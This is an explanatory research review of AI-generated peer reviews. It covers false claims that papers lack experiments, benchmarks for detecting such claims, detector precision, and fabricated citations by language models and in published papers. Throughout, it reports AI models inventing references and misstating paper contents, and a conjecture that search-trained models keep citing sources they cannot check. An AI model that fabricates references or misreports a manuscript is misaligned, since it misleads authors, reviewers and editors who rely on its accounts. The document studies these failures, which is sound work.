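Some false claims say that a paper lacks something it contains. For example, a reviewer may write that the paper reports no ablation when there is one in the appendix. Duarte and colleagues give the example "The method has not been evaluated on open-source LLMs", written about a paper that contains those experiments.

A reviewer needs only one sentence of a paper to report its threshold correctly, but to report correctly that an experiment is missing, the reviewer has to check every page, caption and appendix, and recognise the experiment even if the paper calls it something else. If the experiment is there, the author can refute the claim with a page number.

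Many programs that check reviews run into the same difficulty because they retrieve a few relevant passages for each sentence of a review instead of reading the whole paper. A common method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the review sentence. It should easily find the passage that gives a threshold. But if the review says "there is no ablation", BM25 might return a remark about ablations in the related work and miss a table called "Effect of each component". The checker would then find nothing to contradict the false claim.

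Lin and colleagues tested how well Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, could judge whether a review contained a false claim when given either the whole paper or retrieved passages. They scored its verdicts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the prompt asked for evidence on both sides, the score fell from 0.26 with the whole paper to 0.15 with retrieved passages. With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning it fell from 0.27 to 0.22, and with a prompt containing worked examples it stayed about the same. These scores cover all kinds of false claims, so they don't show how much worse retrieval does on claims that something is missing from the paper.

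The best count of false claims that something is missing from a paper comes from Kim and colleagues' study of Nature-family papers, which found 37. If each of the three models reviewed each of the 82 papers once, with an average of 4.2 criticisms per review, they made about 1,030 criticisms in all, and about one in 28 was such a claim.

AI reviews are especially prone to claiming that a paper lacks something it contains, because they complain about missing baselines more often than human reviews do. They also overlook real omissions. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the only planted errors that every system missed were deletions. To measure both errors, researchers could delete the ablation from half the copies of a set of papers and count how often the reviewer says it is missing in each half.

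HalluPeer is a weak test of whether reviews falsely claim that something is missing from a paper. The first example in its introduction is a baseline wrongly reported as missing, but none of its nine main categories is for such claims. Among the eleven real cases, only the remark about the figure comes close to being one.

### The rates side by side

Duarte and colleagues built a program that detects AI-written reviews. They expected these reviews to contain more false claims than human ones and wondered whether that could help to identify them. They compared the human reviews of 30 ICLR 2021 papers with reviews by four models from 2025: DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B and two versions of Gemini 2.5.

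A language model split each review into single claims. A small classifier then discarded about a quarter of the claims as uncheckable (for example, "the document is well-written"). Finally, Gemini 3.0 Flash received the paper, the review and one claim at a time, and checked whether the claim was plainly false. It was told not to mark a claim as false if the claim could have come from a misunderstanding or faulty reasoning.

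The AI reviews averaged between 0.03 (DeepSeek) and 0.17 (Qwen) false claims per review, compared with 0.32 for the human reviews. The AI reviews also made more claims, about 32 each against 23, so the difference per claim is larger. About one human claim in 73 was false, compared with one in 190 for Qwen and one in 1,100 for DeepSeek.

These rates are based on few cases. The 30 papers probably had about 120 human reviews, which would contain fewer than 40 false claims. Each model wrote roughly 70 reviews, so DeepSeek's 0.03 corresponds to about two false claims. Duarte and colleagues checked verdicts by hand and found them largely accurate. However, the judge worked from the parsed PDF, so it may have marked some accurate human remarks about figures as false.

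King and Worthington found a similar gap with much better human reviewers. Claude Opus 4.8 made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the paid experts who reviewed the same drafts. The comparison may have disadvantaged the experts, because they could also consult supplementary files that Claude did not receive. If claims were checked only against the manuscript, an accurate claim based on a supplementary file could have looked unsupported.

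In the AAAI-26 survey, by contrast, respondents were somewhat more likely to find technical errors in the AI reviews. Factual errors and misreadings were also among the five most common complaints that Biswas and colleagues counted in the written comments.

| Study | What it measured | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duarte and colleagues | Plain contradictions of the paper | 0.32 per review | 0.03–0.17 per review |
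| King and Worthington | Incorrect claims | – | About a third of the human rate |
| Lin and colleagues | Claims that the paper contradicts or does not support | 20 in 1,161 reviews | – |
| Kim and colleagues | Criticisms that scientists did not judge correct | – | About 16%, or 0.7 per review |
| Biswas and colleagues | Readers' agreement that the review contained technical errors | – | 0.22 points above human reviews |

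### Why the results conflict

The studies count different things. Duarte and colleagues' judge did not flag any error that could be a misunderstanding, while a scientist in Kim and colleagues' study would mark a criticism as incorrect whether it came from a misreading or from bad reasoning. Most mistakes in AI reviews may come from bad reasoning, as when a review quotes a sound proof accurately but raises a mistaken objection to it.

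Some studies count an AI comment as a false alarm if no human reviewer made it. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) does this when comparing AI and human comments on 20 computer architecture submissions. It reports many such false alarms, but these comments can be accurate, as most were in Kim and colleagues' study. It also reports that the AI rated the problem at least as severe as the human reviewer did for 83% of the concerns they shared. An author might well call an exaggerated criticism an error, even if it contains no false statement.

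The number of false claims found also depends on who checks. Authors know their papers best and quickly notice a misreading, but they may also treat an unwelcome criticism as a mistake. Experts who read a whole review may overlook a small error that a program would catch by testing each claim separately, which could partly explain why Lin and colleagues' experts found so few false claims in human reviews. At the rate Gemini found in the ICLR reviews, the 1,161 NeurIPS reviews would have contained about 370 false claims, but the experts found 20. The two sets of reviews are three years apart, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference, so at least one of the methods is probably very inaccurate.

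Duarte and colleagues suggest that AI reviews contain fewer false claims because they are more superficial. A vague review contains little that a checker could refute. But vagueness alone would explain the gap only if very few AI claims were checkable. If three quarters of human claims are checkable, about 1.8% of those are false. For Qwen's reviews to have the same error rate among checkable claims, only nine of their 32 claims could be checkable, and only one or two of DeepSeek's. More likely, the models make many checkable but safe claims, such as restatements of the abstract, which would keep the error rate low but make the review of little use.

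The AAAI system had more opportunities to make errors. It went through five rounds, one of which checked equations, proofs and tables, whereas Duarte and colleagues asked for a concise review in a single prompt. Longer reviews are also more likely to contain at least one error. If 1% of all claims were false, a review with 23 claims would have a 21% chance of containing a false one, and a review with 32 claims a 28% chance. Readers judging a whole review could therefore rate the AI review worse even if its claims were just as reliable. The gap of 0.22 is also small enough that differences between the people who rated human and AI reviews could explain much of it.

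Better models can't explain the whole conflict. Claude Opus 4.8 may have done well because it is newer than the GPT-5 that reviewed for AAAI, but Duarte and colleagues' models were from 2025, like GPT-5, and still made fewer false claims than the referees.

### Can a program find the false claims?

Lin and colleagues built HalluPeer to test programs that look for false claims in reviews. They collected 12,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS with about 38,000 human reviews, and left out reviews that fitted poorly with the meta-review because those were more likely to contain errors already. Qwen3-32B then rewrote individual sentences to introduce a chosen kind of error while keeping the referee's style. Another call to the model discarded rewrites that hadn't changed the meaning. The programs had to decide whether a review contained a planted false claim. About half did, so guessing would be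 right about 50% of the time.

| Program | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, a general-purpose verifier | 51% | 51% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 74% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58% | 55% | 89% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63% | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on HalluPeer | 90% | 96% | 85% |

Precision is the share of flagged reviews that contained a planted claim, and recall is the share of altered reviews that the program flagged. General-purpose verifiers, which check whether a document supports a given text, were barely better than chance. GPT-5.2 found most of the altered reviews, but mainly because it flagged most reviews, altered or not. Its figures imply that it flagged about 73% of the unaltered ones.

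GPT-5.2 did better on single sentences, with an accuracy of 80%. But only about a third of the test sentences were altered, so a program that called every sentence sound would have scored about 66%. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged about 16% of the sound sentences. An average review in the collection has 27 sentences, so if these errors were independent, a completely sound review would have less than a 1% chance of receiving no wrong flags. A checker therefore needs a very low error rate per sentence to judge whole reviews reliably.

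Training on HalluPeer raised Qwen3-32B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.62 to 0.90. The trained model also worked on reviews from the other conference and on errors that Llama or Mistral models had inserted, so it had not simply learned patterns specific to Qwen. It may still rely on signs that any model leaves when it edits a human sentence. Lin and colleagues cut each training example to 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, which is too short for a conference paper, so the model can't have learned to search a whole manuscript for evidence.

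### Rare errors and false flags

Half of the reviews in the benchmark contain a false claim, but false claims are much rarer in real reviews. Lin and colleagues had two experts check 1,161 real reviews from NeurIPS 2024 against the papers, without using a detector. The experts found 20 false claims, which Lin and colleagues count as 20 positive reviews, or 1.7% of the sample. Lin and colleagues then ran several detectors on the same reviews.

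| Program | Caught, out of 20 | Wrongly flagged, out of 1,141 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on HalluPeer | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The trained detector flagged every review that contained a false claim, but it also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews. Because there were 57 times as many sound reviews as faulty ones, only 20 of its 272 flags were right.

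The share of flags that are right is

*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the share of reviews with a false claim, *s* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of sound reviews that it flags by mistake. With *π* = 0.017, *s* = 1 and *f* = 0.221, the result is 7%. If half of the reviews contained a false claim, as in the benchmark, the same detector would be right 82% of the time.

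A larger sample gave a similar result. Lin and colleagues ran their detector on 13,803 reviews from NeurIPS 2024 and checked 200 consecutive flags by hand. Only 11 (5.5%) were genuine, and these are the real cases in the first table. Some of the wrong flags were on unsupported sentences in which the referee had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

Lin and colleagues recommend their detector as a first screen, with a person or a stronger model checking what it flags. It would reduce 1,161 reviews to 272, which is still a lot to read to find 20 errors. Claude Opus 4.7, with only a prompt and no special training, flagged 20 reviews, 17 of them correctly. It missed three false claims, and with so few cases its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 97%. It is useful because its false-flag rate is only 0.3%. By the formula above, when false claims are this rare,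 even a detector that catches all of them needs a false-flag rate below about 1.7% for most of its flags to be right.

All of these reviews count as human ones, and the share of flags that are correct depends on how common false claims are. If no AI review had more than one false claim, Duarte and colleagues' averages would suggest that between 3% and 17% of AI reviews contain one. At those rates, between 12% and 48% of the trained detector's flags would be correct, if it caught every false claim and raised false flags at the same rate.

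### Checking a draft against the manuscript

An AI reviewer can also check its own draft. The AAAI-26 system used a self-critique prompt to have GPT-5 check its draft against the paper and flag unsupported claims, factual problems, and unclear or incomplete citations. GPT-5 then had to fix these problems in the final version.

This was the system's only overall check of the draft against the manuscript. The automatic critic that graded the finished reviews was a different model, OpenAI's o4-mini. It did not receive the paper, so it could detect offensive language or a missing section but not a misreported number.

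Biswas and colleagues measured how many planted flaws the system found, but not how many false claims the self-critique removed. The results suggest that drafting and revision did little harm overall, since the final reviews caught 64% of the planted flaws and the individual rounds, each tested on its own kind of flaw, caught 61%. The team saved the output of every stage, so someone could compare the number of false claims in a sample of drafts with the number in the final versions.

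The evidence from other systems is indirect. MARG covered fewer of the referees' points without its checking step, but coverage doesn't measure how many comments are false.

On HalluPeer, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 16% of sound sentences. A checker with that error rate would wrongly flag about four sentences in an average review, and deleting everything it flagged would remove good criticisms along with the false claims. Claude Opus 4.7's result is more encouraging, but it was checking other people's reviews. A model that checks its own draft may repeat its original misreading of an equation. At AAAI, the later stages also received the results of all the earlier ones, so the self-critique started with any earlier misreading in its context.

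A fresh call to the model, without the earlier notes, would avoid that last problem. A model from another company might also help, although Mueller's results on shared mistakes suggest that the gain would be limited. The checker should also have to quote the passage that refutes a claim before changing anything. When a review says an experiment is missing, the checker should search for it under several possible names.

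After that, only the people who read the review can correct it. Authors are well placed to do so, but at AAAI-26, authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase received their reviews with the decision, too late to point out a false claim.

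## Do AI reviews invent citations?

An AI reviewer that searches the web seldom invents citations. Biswas and colleagues checked 100 of the AAAI-26 reviews, which contained 1,356 citations, and found no invented ones. Models that cite from memory invent from a tenth to nearly all of their references, depending on the model and the request. Reviews that human referees had a chatbot write have drawn complaints about invented citations, but the rate has not been measured.

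### How a model invents a reference

A model that cites from memory writes a reference one token at a time, like any other text, without looking anything up. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, explain that the model combines authors, title words and venues that often occur together in a field, such as the author name "Vaswani" and the conference NeurIPS. Because references follow a rigid format, the result looks real whether or not the work exists.

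Language models usually get references to famous papers right, because their training data repeats them so often. When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests, the titles that recurred were well-known ones such as "U-Net". But the share of references they could not match to a real title rose from 28% for works dated 2000 to 99% for works dated 2025. Reviews need recent references most, since an author is more likely to have missed a paper from last year than a classic.

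A web search puts a real record into the context window, and the model can copy the title, authors and venue from it, but it doesn't always copy them correctly. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash searched for 97.4% of the references they had to write. When they searched, they got 84.2% of the details right, but only about 65% for recent papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models can still invent citations after searching.

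A citation in a review can go wrong in three ways, and they cost the author different amounts of work:

- The work exists, but the review gives the wrong author, year or venue. The author usually finds it in a minute.
- The work exists but doesn't support the point. A review might claim that an earlier paper already solved the problem when it solved a different one. The author has to read that paper to answer.
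- The work doesn't exist. If the review asks for a comparison with it, the author can't run the comparison and can't prove that there is no such paper, only that several searches failed. An area chair with a batch of papers to handle may take that for an excuse.

### Rates for models citing from memory

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models without web search for references in four fields, from structural engineering to language processing, and looked up all 69,557 references in three scholarly databases. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in each of 40 areas of computer science. Some runs allowed web search, but this had no consistent effect. The table shows the share of references that each study failed to match to a real work.

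| Model | Naser | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 21.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5 | – | 50.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | – |
| Hunyuan-A13B | – | 94.9% |

The request matters nearly as much as the model. Xu and colleagues asked for a fixed number of references, so a model that can produce only six real ones when asked for ten has to invent the other four. GPT-5-mini did best in Naser's test, perhaps partly because it gave fewer references than most of the other models. The rate of invented references also varied by field, with the average across Xu and colleagues' models ranging from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries.

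Naser's rates are probably a little high. When a model with web search rechecked 75 of the references missing from the databases, 8 turned out to be real. Naser calls the rates conservative, but counting real works as invented raises them.

Newer models aren't reliably better. GPT-5-mini invented citations far less often than GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 invented them more often than Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) covers later models, again without web search. The five released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their answers and got 31.8% correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it answered only about half the time. Declining to answer is the right behaviour in a review, since an author loses little if the model leaves out a reference it can't recall.

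Some 2026 models may invent more citations than earlier ones because their developers trained them to search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), which tested open models on mathematics, found that DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models from 2026 cite far more than those from 2025, and that their average answer contains more fake references. The paper conjectures that training with search tools rewarded the models for citing sources, and that they keep citing when the tools are gone. If so, a conference that turns off web search to protect confidentiality could get more invented citations from a newer model than from an older one.

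*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) reports the best result, with all 44 references that ChatGPT Pro 5.5 supplied for one literature review being correct. Because the sample is so small, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

All of these tests asked for references, which a referee's prompt may not do. Naser's control runs put the same questions to the ten models without requesting sources, and a program found no citations in the 3,030 answers. But the program counted a mention only if it had at least two of three things: an author and year, a journal or conference name, and an identifier or page number. It would have missed a bare "compare with Smith et al. (2023)", which is how referees usually name earlier work.

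### The AAAI-26 check

GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, about a year before it reviewed for AAAI-26, so it couldn't have cited the latest work from memory, but it could search the web. Biswas and colleagues told it to cite only published work from relevant venues and to disregard preprints. Every final review had to include a list of references.

To check the result, the team drew 100 reviews at random and ran their citations through a tool from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detectors. The tool matched 1,346 of the 1,356 citations to published work with the right authors, title and venue. It labelled eight "unsure" and two "fake". The team checked these ten by hand and found that all eight unsure ones were real. One of the "fakes" was a technical manual, which the tool doesn't cover, and the other was a real paper cited with the wrong venue.

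The team found no invented citations in 100 reviews, but as many as 3% of all 22,977 reviews, or about 690, could plausibly contain one. It inspected only the citations that the tool had flagged, so it would have missed any invented one that the tool wrongly matched. The tool also doesn't check whether a cited paper supports the reviewer's point.

King and Worthington also report no fabricated sources in their comparison of Claude Opus 4.8 with paid experts. Half of the AI reviews came from the version without web search. If those were as free of fabricated sources as the rest, one reason may be that the model tends to decline when unsure. Another may be that the review instructions asked for constructive comments, not a bibliography.

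Both results come from systems that researchers carefully built and tested. Neither study compared the same system's reviews of the same papers with and without web search, so it isn't clear how much the search contributed to the results.

### The complaints at ICLR 2026

A referee who pastes a paper into a chatbot has none of those safeguards. ICLR makes its reviews public, and in November 2025 authors began to complain that AI had written some of the reviews they received. One author reported a review with 40 AI-generated questions. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* describes another team that withdrew its paper in protest because the reviews asked for experiments that the team said were already in the text.

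The best-known figure comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). Pangram Labs, which sells an AI-text detector, ran it on all the reviews and classed 15,899 (21%) as fully AI-generated. More than half showed some AI involvement. As a control, Emi ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it classed none as fully AI-generated.

The control doesn't cover human reviews that a chatbot only polished. ICLR allows polishing, and the detector Gusev used flagged many such reviews, so the 21% may include some referees who formed their own judgement.

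ICLR responded to the complaints on November 19. Its rules make referees responsible for what they post, whatever tool they used, so invented references in a very poor review breach its code of ethics. The organisers asked authors who had received such reviews to send evidence confidentially to the area chairs, and warned that the referees responsible could have their own submissions rejected.

ICLR reports in its retrospective on the 2026 conference that the organisers then ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which ones both detectors had classed as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs could consider this when they reported low-quality reviews, and referees who are reported repeatedly will lose their place in the reviewer pool. ICLR does not say how many referees it punished or how many reviews contained invented references.

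The 21% is an estimate of AI use, and the complaints don't show how often AI reviews invent citations. Estimating that rate from AI use would require knowing how many works these reviews cite and whether the referees' chatbots could search the web. In *AI-assisted peer review*, Babker (2026) notes that published estimates of invented citations in peer reviews "remain limited" and warns against overstating the risk.

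### Invented references in submitted papers

Much of the alarm over fake citations concerns those that authors or their chatbots put in papers and that referees should have caught. GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and reported 100 invented references in 53 of them, after its staff had checked each one. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts these references into five types.

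| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | A paper on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe", in a real journal that never published it |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27 | A real paper with two authors missing, one added, and the wrong conference and year |
| Identifier hijacking | 4 | An invented title and author list, with a preprint number that belongs to an unrelated paper |
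| Placeholder | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Semantic hallucination | 1 | A plausible title under the name of a researcher who wrote similar articles |

Not all 100 references are strictly invented, because the example in the second row is a real paper with wrong details. The categories also overlap, since most total fabrications have plausible titles too. Ansari, the only person who classified the references, gave each one both a primary and a secondary type. This guaranteed the finding, which Ansari emphasizes, that every reference showed two kinds of failure at once.

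One of the fabrications had appeared in an early version of someone else's preprint. Ansari suggests that a model learned the fake reference from its training data. The authors could also have copied it from the preprint themselves. Xu and colleagues found one faulty reference in 16 different papers, and people copied references without reading them long before chatbots existed.

Three to five referees read each of the NeurIPS papers, and they missed even the author name "Firstname Lastname". But GPTZero looked only at accepted papers, so its 100 cases can't show how many invented references the referees did catch. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references with their published versions, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The true catch rate may be higher, because the sample excludes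 papers that journals rejected over their references.

Zhao and colleagues also estimate that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. They compared the share of untraceable references with the share before ChatGPT to account for typing errors and gaps in the databases.

Referees miss these references mostly because they don't check thoroughly. In Xu and colleagues' survey, which had 94 usable responses, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not. Spot checks wouldn't help much. The conference papers in their archive cite 39 works on average, and most of the affected NeurIPS papers had only one or two bad references. A referee who looked up ten of 39 references would find a single invented one about a quarter of the time.

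### Do AI reviewers catch bad references?

There is little evidence on AI reviewers, and most of it concerns papers that misreport real works. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 45 errors of this kind in astrophysics papers and 45 in machine-learning papers. The subtle errors slightly changed a number from the cited work, and the blatant ones reversed its conclusion.

With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 22% of the citation errors in astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4%. Skepthical, which has to retrieve the cited papers, caught 47%. A Claude-based coding agent that could fetch papers but didn't have to caught 27% with detailed instructions. Requiring retrieval seems to help, although Skepthical also combines models from three companies.

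In machine learning, Skepthical's advantage disappeared. It caught 53%, while Claude and GPT-5.5 caught between 58% and 60% with detailed instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models know the machine learning literature better. A journal in a field with fewer papers online should therefore expect results closer to those for astrophysics, or worse.

Detecting references to works that don't exist is a different task, and models did badly in the one direct test of it. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, one at a time and with web search on. The models were right 38% of the time on average. That is suspiciously low, since guessing would score about 50%, and unusable answers that counted as wrong may explain part of it. The highest-scoring model, at 56%, rejected nearly every reference, including 44 of the 50 valid ones.

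Conference organisers have preferred to check references with programs separate from the AI reviewers. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference with AI systems as lead authors, three AI reviewers scored the 253 complete submissions, and another program searched the web for each reference. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that the program found nothing suspicious in only 111 submissions (44%). They don't report whether the AI reviewers noticed the suspicious references.

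Citation checkers also raise false alarms. Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530 references in published papers, but only 29% were invalid. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) put the rate of fabricated references in AI survey papers at 17%. The corrected version, which took the references from the papers' source files, puts it at about 0.14%. ICLR's checker flagged real papers whose foreign-language titles the authors had translated, so at least three people looked at each flagged submission before the organisers rejected it.

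The same procedure would work on AI reviews, and it would take little work. GPTZero's tool flagged ten citations in 100 AAAI reviews. At that rate, a person would have had to look up about 2,300 citations to check the whole conference.
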